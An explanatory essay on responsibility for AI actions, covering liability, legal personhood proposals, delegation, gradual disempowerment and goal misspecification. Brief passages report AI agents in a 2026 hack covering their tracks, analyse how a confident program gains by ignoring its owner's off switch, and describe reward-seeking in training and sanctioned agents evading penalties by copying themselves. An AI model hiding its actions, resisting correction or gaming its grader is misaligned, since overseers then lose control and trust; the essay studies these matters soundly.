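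Accepting liability means little unless someone can pay. An AI agent has no money, so a company or a deposit has to cover the liability. Elsewhere the paper proposes that agents put up a financial stake before they start. That stake could compensate the shop's customers, but it would leave the culpability gap open because nobody would be to blame. Stopping to ask does more, because it returns a choice to a person. But the paper warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. A reviewer who cannot keep up would be a crumple zone, with formal authority over a chain of agents but little real control. The proposal would probably work best with few firebreaks, placed before irreversible actions.

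### Is there really a gap?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that nobody has control. He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even if they do not control its individual decisions, and that being in command can make them responsible. This is a good reply to the view that only detailed control counts. The shop's owner can switch the pricing program off, and to that extent controls whether it keeps charging $40. But Matthias holds that responsibility also requires knowledge. An officer who had no reason to expect an attack on surrendering soldiers lacked the knowledge that blame normally requires, even if it would have been easy to leave the weapon on the ground.

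Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) disputes the premise that all responsibility requires the same control and foresight. People hold each other responsible in several ways, including demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and one may be appropriate when another is not. The relapsed patient's family, for example, can demand an explanation even from a blameless developer. Tigard is right that Matthias's conclusion is too broad. But if nobody deserves blame for the relapse, the culpability gap remains even though the family has a right to an explanation.

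Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some culpability gaps exist but deny that they are new or that they must be a moral problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their argument, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. It can accept the same of AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming its conclusion, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people dispute what it means for AI. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to work out standards of reasonable care for AI. Wherever people can agree on them, Simpson and Müller have a good answer to Matthias's lift example.

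Danaher goes furthest, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He can accept every premise about control and foresight, but he rejects the assumption that responsibility gaps should always be closed. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Danaher argues that leaving it to a machine can spare people some of that burden, but only if they accept that nobody is responsible.

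This might benefit the doctor, but someone still has to tell the machine whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, and that decision is tragic too. A hospital could also use the machine to avoid questions about why it had only one ventilator. Danaher's argument is therefore most convincing when people have chosen the goal openly and every option involves some wrong. It does not apply to the surrendering soldiers, because the weapon could have spared them.

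## The view that the machine itself should answer

Sparrow ruled out holding an autonomous weapon responsible because nobody could punish it. Some authors think people could still hold certain machines, or organisations that include them, to account, even if no machine can deserve blame as a person does. Something would then have to answer for the harm even when no person is at fault, as with the patient's relapse.

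### Wrongdoing without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate whether something can do good or evil from whether it is responsible. On their account, a moral agent only has to respond to its surroundings, change its own state without a prompt, and alter the rules by which it changes. It needs no free will, feelings or other mental states. The shop's pricing program arguably meets all three conditions, since it reacts to sales, reprices every hour unprompted and revises its own estimate of demand.

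The verdict depends on which features an observer considers. A customer who sees only the prices may think the program's rules changed during the cold spell, while a programmer who reads the code sees one fixed procedure. Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is $36 for a heater, the program does evil when it charges $40.

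This lets people identify a harmful program and switch it off before they have settled who is to blame. But the standard is crude, since one heater priced at $37 among 1,752,000 prices a year would make the program evil. It also provides very limited accountability, because it identifies the machine as the source of the act, but a machine can meet all the criteria without being able to explain what it did or bear any consequences.

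### The comparison with companies

The law already holds one kind of non-human agent, the organisation, to account. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies, courts and states have goals of their own, because nobody can explain their behaviour well unless they assume this. List suggests that these organisations are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

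A company's decisions can differ from those of everyone in it. Suppose three directors agree to launch a ferry service only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and each doubts a different condition. They vote on each condition separately, and each passes two to one. The company then launches a service that every director opposes. In earlier work, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed formally that a group's judgements can differ from its members' in this way.

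List illustrates the resulting gap with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would have held the company itself responsible, along with any individuals at fault. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that this kind of reasoning supports civil and even criminal liability for companies.

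The wish to fill a gap does not by itself justify blaming whatever caused the harm, or people could blame a hurricane. List therefore sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible:

- moral agency: it can judge what is right and wrong, and act on those judgements
- knowledge: it has the information it needs to judge its options, or can reasonably get it
- control: it can choose between those options.

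A well-organised company can meet these conditions, for instance through an ethics committee, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with reasons. List sees no barrier in principle to a machine that does the same. Engineers could program moral rules into the machine, which would make it easier to check, but someone would have to write the rules down. They could instead train it on thousands of moral decisions, which might capture human judgement better but would make the machine harder to check.

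When List wrote this, no AI system came close to meeting the conditions. Current language models can discuss at length whether an act was permissible, which is part of what List requires. But a fluent justification may not describe what caused the act, and a system that can state a rule may still break it.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets the conditions or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection is a good one if the aim is to find someone to blame, but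 it matters less if the aim is compensation, since an insurer can pay for a fire it did not cause.

### Which machine did it?

Anyone who wants to hold a machine to account must first identify it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a cluster of short-lived agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The short-lived agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection.

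Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a person, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals.

They think that thin identification is not enough, because often no person could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. They compare the situation to a Wal-Mart employee going on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should be liable if it hired or supervised the employee carelessly, but a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would be absurd, because the employee knows about the plan and can prevent the murders by not committing them.

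Thick identification matters because a penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the law punishes Anna for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can seize them, so the law has to treat the twins as a single agent.

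Copies of an AI could resemble either pair. A copy loses little by being replaced with another copy if its goal is that the task gets done, but it loses everything if its goal is to do the task itself. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, so it is hard to tell which goal a copy has.

### Penalties that change what a machine does

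Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form to solve both problems, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners. An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions. For example, one copy of the AI might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with the master key or one of these permissions would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not argue in its defense that a subordinate had exceeded its authority.

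Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace the permissions to the master key and the owner. That record would show who authorised an act, but not why. List therefore favours adding an "ethical black box", an idea from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store what a system sensed and what was happening inside it.

The A-corp is also meant to produce thick identification without anyone having to work out the AI systems' goals. Whatever its goal, an AI agent needs money and computing power. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals would risk losing both, so it has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that got this wrong would run out of money, and the survivors would tend to act as single agents. Competition could plausibly produce this coherence, but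 it does not select for obeying the law, because an A-corp that breaks the law and escapes detection also keeps its money.

If an A-corp ran the heater shop, a court could fine it. Suppose the law caps the price at $36 in a cold spell. At that price the shop would sell 48 heaters and make (36 − 20) × 48 = $768 a week, compared with $800 at $40. Breaking the law brings in an extra $32 a week. If inspectors catch one such week in 20, the fine must exceed 32 × 20 = $640 for obeying the law to be more profitable on average.

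Even then, the pricing program will keep to the cap only if its formula for profit includes the expected fine. Otherwise it will go on charging $40 until someone changes it. For a program this simple, adding the cap to the code would be easier. Fines make more sense for agents with so many possible actions that nobody could list the forbidden ones in advance. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. It can show that models respond to penalties in the situations it presents, but this is weak evidence that the risk of a fine would restrain an agent through months of unsupervised work.

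### Assigning duties case by case

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of duties and rights that a society can separate and assign as the situation requires, without settling what an AI really is. For example, an AI could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

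The main precedent for suing the machine itself comes from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. Owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, but a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Anyone it harms is in much the same position as a claimant when the shipowner has disappeared.

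Other legal persons have different rights and duties. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. That status mainly gives people duties towards the river, whereas the ship's status makes it answerable for damage. An AI could similarly have a duty to pay for harm without any claim to protection. List also separates such duties from rights, and would give AI systems legal rights only where this served people or other beings that matter in themselves.

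To make sure there is something to seize, Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable for the slave's business only up to the fund's value. An AI agent might likewise need registered capital or insurance before it could operate.

Unlike a ship, however, an AI agent can copy itself. A sanctioned agent might carry on as a copy with new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon an indebted company and start another. Leibo and colleagues suggest that model providers could refuse to serve agents without valid registration. Penalties could also extend to an agent's supervisors, who would lose some of their permissions, and to new agents from the same source, which would face closer checks. These measures depend on wide cooperation, because an agent that can run on a freely downloadable model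 does not need a provider's permission.

### What replaces the people inside a company

When a court fines a company, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. If the fine is not enough, a court can send a guilty director to prison. List acknowledges that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and set it running. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, considers this difference decisive because a company can be morally responsible through its human members, which a designed machine lacks.

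List would reply that responsibility depends on whether the whole system responds to moral reasons, not on what it is made of. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a responsible machine is impossible. But a company can rely on its members' judgement from the day it opens, while engineers would have to build the ability to respond to moral reasons into a machine and show that it works.

In the A-corp, the need for resources is at best a partial substitute for the fear of loss. An AI that runs a nearly bankrupt A-corp has almost nothing left to lose, whereas a human director in that position still has prison to fear. Resources also matter little to an agent with a single task to finish. If its goal is to win one auction, a fine that arrives the following month cannot affect that goal unless the agent was built to care about fines.

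People can alter machines directly, which they cannot do to a company's staff. Leibo and colleagues count reform among the purposes of sanctions, and a developer that finds a fault can correct it in every copy it controls. This may prevent further harm better than a fine would. But such a correction is a consequence for the machine only in a weak sense, and a person has to decide on it and carry it out.

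The comparison with companies works best when the machine is part of a company. Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* discusses networks whose agents are people, programs and groups that use programs. The heater shop is a small example, with a human owner whom customers can embarrass, persuade or sue.

### Whether the owners escape

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. According to List, the roboticist Noel Sharkey responded that manufacturers were merely trying to escape responsibility for their machines. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that a European Commission expert group advised against a separate legal personality for AI in 2019. The EU has since withdrawn the idea, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and *Law at the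 Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI has yet received legal personhood.

Sharkey's charge holds for some proposals. *Operational Agency* describes one in which an AI would carry insurance to compensate its victims, while its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. A developer who was merely careless would face little risk of liability.

Most defenders of the view want to keep people liable as well. List points out that a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors, and would hold people responsible for an AI's actions to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the owners of an A-corp could lose everything they invested in it. Courts could also pursue the owners' personal assets if they gave it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Anyone who ordered the wrongdoing, or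 built the AI negligently, would be directly liable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also accepts that AI systems could have corporate structures, provided any limits on liability are transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies.

Blameless owners would still avoid paying for some of the harm. Suppose an A-corp is adequately funded with $50,000 and causes $300,000 of harm that its owner could not have prevented. The victims receive $50,000 and bear the other $250,000 themselves, although the owner stood to profit. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a way to encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. Compulsory insurance would also help, if it covered large enough claims.

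List mentions strict liability as a simpler remedy. It makes owners or operators pay for any harm their system does, even if they were not at fault, and it does not require the machine to be a legal person. Leibo and colleagues doubt that naming a responsible owner is enough, partly because owners can argue that they did not control or foresee what the AI decided. Strict liability removes that defence, but it does not help when the owner is dead, bankrupt or impossible to find, which is when victims most need the machine to have its own money or insurance.

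## How much should be handed over

Liability and insurance deal with harm after a machine has caused it. If the transfer of agency is a matter of degree, people can also decide beforehand which decisions to hand over.

### Judgment and accuracy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them "tasks that demand wisdom", even if the computers seemed to manage them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy this way. Weizenbaum was appalled. He distinguished deciding, which is calculation that a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgment that he thought people get from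 living a human life.

One of Weizenbaum's examples was the Vietnam War, in which officers used computers they did not understand to pick the hamlets to bomb. He also wanted researchers to leave speech recognition alone, partly because governments might use it to listen in on telephone calls. This argument was less convincing because, although the fear was reasonable, few people today would give up dictation software over it.

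Weizenbaum also attacked a question from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested part of this question in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program on several years of arrests in New York City, where judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned, they used the fact that some judges release far more people than others. In their simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40% fewer people without more missed dates.

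Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts such as doctors and psychologists. The mere fact that a decision has always called for judgment is therefore a poor reason for people to keep it. When judges predict badly, they jail some defendants who would have returned to court.

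The bail program's predictions cannot settle whether a city should prefer fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail, which is a choice in Weizenbaum's sense. It may often be best to hand over only part of a job, letting the machine make the prediction while people decide the trade-off.

### Time and money

Machines can also be faster and cheaper, and some decisions, such as emergency braking, leave no time for a person to decide. In the repricing shop, checking every price would take 4,870 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that would cost $97,400, probably more than the checks could save.

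Delegation can also give people new choices. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer might use an AI agent to dispute a hospital bill that they would otherwise have paid. The shop's owner, freed from pricing, can decide whether to open a second branch. But these gains in agency may go to different people from the losses. If the shop used to employ someone to set the prices, the owner gains time while the employee loses a wage and the power to make those decisions.

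### Decisions that people must be able to question

Accuracy may not be enough when a decision is made in the public's name. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in decisions. The argument borrows from an older debate about whether experts should rule. Even if experts reach better decisions, citizens can object to obeying people whose reasons they cannot assess. Danaher's version runs roughly as follows:

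1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the reasons for them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves improve.

Suppose a tax office uses a program to pick whom to audit. If the program is secret, publishing it would help. Danaher is more worried about programs that nobody could understand even after publication. Putting an official in charge changes little if the official cannot understand the program either. But refusing to use it would let more tax fraud go undetected. Danaher is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and adapting to them.

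The first premise is rather demanding. Few citizens can follow the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, but most people do not think this alone makes the rates illegitimate. They rely on specialists, journalists and elected representatives to question the bank for them. An audit program might be acceptable in the same way if someone outside the tax office can test it and a taxpayer can challenge the result. The argument is also weak in the case of the repricing shop, since customers who dislike its prices can go elsewhere.

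### When an obedient machine narrows the choices

Weizenbaum and Danaher worry about decisions passing from people to machines. A person may also lose agency to a machine that does exactly what the person wants. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) criticise the common idea that an AI system is safe if its behaviour matches people's intentions. This idea treats intentions as fixed, but people form them partly in response to their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems. A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences can change the world to fit those preferences, or change the preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues argue that a capable enough system will tend to do the second, even if it does not seek power and nobody intended this.

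Relying on an assistant's recommendations can shrink a person's choices. Suppose an assistant recommends one of three equally good suppliers to a shop's owner each week, based on a score out of 10. All three start at 7, and after each order the supplier's score moves halfway towards the owner's rating. The second supplier makes one late delivery, which the owner rates 3, so its score drops to 7 + ½ × (3 − 7) = 5. From then on the assistant recommends only the other two, which the owner is happy to accept, so the second supplier never gets an order that could raise its score. After another unlucky delivery, only one supplier is left, even though the assistant was honest throughout and the owner approved every order.

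Mitelut and colleagues simulated a related kind of learning, in which truthful and non-coercive AI systems recommended actions. Random biases grew, and the simulated people lost options. When the AI could also affect people's values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated learners were simple, whereas real people get bored and ask their friends, so the results show that the process is possible but not how quickly it would affect real people.

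Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of human agency a separate objective that a system must pursue alongside its other goals. An assistant with this objective would sometimes recommend the second supplier, at some cost, to keep the option open. But they concede that defining agency precisely enough is hard even in the simplest settings. They also expect AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating, because people will not be able to predict the effects themselves. That would hand machines another important decision, how much agency people have left. They also suggest a fixed limit on how far a system may influence values, which avoids this difficulty if anyone can measure the influence.

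### How small handovers add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from one person to a whole society. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, as well as vote. The argument does not require any AI system to rebel or any single large mistake. It goes roughly like this:

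1. A machine becomes better or cheaper than people at some task, and a firm or government office hands the task over.
2. Competitors do the same, because those that refuse have higher costs or slower decisions.
3. As this spreads, institutions depend less on people's work and cooperation, and people lose the power that came from being able to withhold them.
4. Institutions that run mostly on AI use their money and influence to shape laws and culture, which makes further handovers easier.
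5. People eventually want to reverse the process, but they no longer have the means.

Each handover can be sensible by itself, yet a series of them can leave people making far fewer decisions than anyone proposed. Suppose a company makes 100 kinds of decision, and every three months it hands over to machines 5% of those that people still make. The first handover covers only five kinds, perhaps including stock orders and delivery routes. After five years people make 100 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 of the 100 kinds, and after ten years about 13.

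The early steps are familiar from earlier waves of automation. The third has a partial precedent in oil-dependent countries. Many political scientists argue that governments with oil revenue need their taxpayers less and so have less reason to listen to them, though others dispute how strong the effect is. The last two steps are speculation. People also created new kinds of work after earlier waves, and voters can tax AI-run firms while they still have the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* is most persuasive about competition, since a firm that wants to keep people in charge may be unable to afford it unless its rivals do the same. This is a reason for industry-wide limits.

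### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and they apply the same reasoning to other decisions. They consider it irrational, or even unethical, to refuse control to an AI that could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

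Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that where lives and safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", although people might make worse decisions than the AI. In contrast, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

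Amodei answered the same day, calling the suggestion that people should surrender their free will to AI "absurd" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", which is close to Danaher's point about public decisions. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

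The two sides' stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest. At a conference that month, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei also calling the handover of governance a "terrible idea". Amodei distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him saying that more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He would still accept some limits on tasks, such as when automation destroys jobs too quickly or AI builds the next generation of AI without enough supervision.

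The distinction between governing and completing a task works in clear cases, but many tasks involve both. A program that decides who receives housing benefit completes a task for the housing office and also governs the applicants. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That would be governance by almost any definition. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, enough completed tasks could also amount to a handover of society that nobody approved. Castro quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Harari, that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

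Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation is hard to judge from speeches. A better test is whether a company builds machines that treat their goals differently. At least two proposals describe how to do that.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Wiener warned that people must give a machine the purpose they really want, which assumes that they can state it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks they usually cannot. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) summarises Russell's objection to what he calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell names the difficulty after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then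 could not eat. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do.

A machine that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason to accept correction. Suppose the pricing program is considering charging $40 for the heater during the cold spell. It calculates a 60% chance that the owner would approve, in which case the change is worth the extra $200 of profit, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, because angry customers would stay away and leave the shop $250 worse off overall. Charging $40 without asking is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250 = $20 on average. Leaving the price alone, or being switched off, is worth nothing extra. If the program asks first, the owner allows the good change and stops the bad one, so asking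 is worth 0.6 × 200 = $120 on average.

In general, if *u* is the value of an action to the person, then

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person decide. The right side is the best the machine can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that the result depends on how uncertain the machine is and how reliably the person decides. The heater example shows why.

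| Average value of each option | Program 60% sure of approval | Program 95% sure of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $40 without asking | $20 | $177.50 |
| Ask an owner who is never wrong | $120 | $190 |
| Ask an owner who is wrong one time in five | $76 | $149.50 |

An unsure program should ask even a fallible owner. But a program that is 95% sure does better, by its own calculation, if it ignores an owner who is wrong one time in five. Ignoring the owner might be fine if the program's confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly for the cases where the machine is confident and mistaken, and in those cases it has no incentive to ask. Each question also takes some of the owner's time, so a program that repriced 200 products an hour could ask about very few of them.

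Wright and Sparks approve of the uncertainty but think Russell should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are pointless or wrong, and Russell's machine would help them anyway. Wright and Sparks want machines to consider which ends are good, as well as what people want and how to get it. They argue that a machine unsure which ends were good would have a deeper reason to consult people, whereas in Russell's account the uncertainty looks like something added to keep the machine under control.

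Wright and Sparks correctly argue that satisfying preferences is not always good, and Mitelut and colleagues add that a machine that learns preferences from behaviour may have helped to shape that behaviour. But Wright and Sparks's remedy would transfer more agency to machines than Russell's. Under a fixed objective, people choose the end, and under Russell's proposal, the machine has to work out what end they have in mind. Wright and Sparks would let it judge whether that end is worth pursuing. If the shop's program concluded that the owner should care less about profit, the owner would presumably want to be able to overrule it, which would again raise the question of who makes the final decision.

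### Failing the task instead of breaking a rule

Microsoft has proposed fixed rules that take priority over any goal. On 14 September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Under the draft, a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). The code ranks above the instructions of the business that deploys the model, which rank above the wishes of the model's users.

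About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July hack at Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it "a warning shot", according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would have stopped at the boundary and accepted a worse result. That rule is stricter than a fine, because no amount of extra profit justifies breaking it.

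Several other provisions limit how far a model can extend its own authority:

- It may not resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.
- Unsupervised work needs an agreed stopping condition, after which the model needs new permission to continue.
- Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems do not count as instructions unless someone with authority makes them so.
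- A model may not widen its goals by itself, and any agents it delegates to must obey at least the same limits, as Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports.

The draft also rejects legal personhood for AI, so Microsoft would not support making the machine itself answer for harm.

So far these are plans. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training when it published the draft. It intended to revise the code by the end of 2026 and use the new version to guide models from 2027. Hennis points out that the code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and that Microsoft calls it a "north star" and does not guarantee that its present models follow it. The word "meaningfully" also means that someone, quite possibly the model, has to judge which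 violations are serious enough to stop for.

Rules also stop only what their writers foresaw. If the law capped the heater's price at $36, a model that followed the draft would charge $36 and report that it had missed its profit target. Without a cap, it could charge $40 in the cold spell without asking anyone, since that price breaks no rule and serves the goal the owner gave it. Russell's machine would ask the owner first if it were unsure enough.

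## Does choosing the goal settle what the machine does?

The view that whoever sets the goal is still the agent depends partly on the factual claim that a machine always pursues goals and stays within limits that people set. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on a different claim, that learning machines can act in ways nobody could foresee. A theorem, several experiments and two well-documented incidents from 2026 bear on both claims.

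### Goals that leave something out

A goal can be precise and still incomplete. Suppose the owner of a small firm has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between sales and service. If *s* hours go to sales and *q* to service, the week is worth

√*s* + √*q*, where *s* + *q* = 100

to the owner. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a job adds less than the one before. An even split is best, and is worth √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. But sales hours are what the firm's scheduling program can count, so the owner tells it to maximise those and does not mention service. The firm starts with 20 hours on sales, and the program gradually moves staff across.

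| Hours on sales | Hours on service | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

For the first 30 hours, pursuing the program's goal also serves the owner's interests. After that, each transfer does harm, and the week ends up worth much less than at the start. The program has not malfunctioned, and a better one would only have reached 10 sooner.

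Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives the machine a goal that includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so the machine can eventually raise one only by lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the goal will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it to score a little higher. This need not be a disaster, since the firm's owner still has a week worth 10.

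The second theorem specifies when it is a disaster. Pick any level of value, however low. A machine that keeps pursuing an incomplete goal will eventually push the person below that level, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than the chosen level. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact, and this holds for every level.)
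- At least one attribute that the goal leaves out can fall low enough.

The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the machine's goal among those the person would still accept. From there, the machine can raise its score further by taking a little more from an attribute the goal leaves out. The state it is heading for must therefore be one the person would not accept.

The firm avoids the worst outcome because service cannot fall below zero hours. An attribute such as customers' goodwill can fall much further, since customers can turn to boycotts and lawsuits. The theorem holds whatever method the machine uses, but it assumes that the goal never changes and that the machine never stops optimising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore lists the theorem among the works on limiting how hard a machine optimises.

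Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show ways to avoid this result, one of which is to make the machine leave everything outside its goal unchanged. If the firm had started with 20 hours on sales, 60 on service and 20 idle, the program could have reassigned only the idle hours, and the week's value would have risen from 12.2 to 14.1. This is difficult because the machine would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

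Another way is for the owner to keep revising the goal, in this case by stopping the program at 50 hours. This guarantees an improvement only if the goal covers what matters most at the time, and the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The last requirement is close to Wiener's point about the bottle factory.

The theorem partly supports both sides of the dispute. Anyone who knew the goal and the firm's resources could have predicted that service would end at zero. In that sense the goal settled the outcome, but the owner never chose to abolish service. Because the outcome was predictable, it doesn't support Matthias's argument, which requires outcomes that people could not foresee.

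### Goals that come from training

The theorem assumes that the machine pursues the goal it is given, which is less certain for language models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

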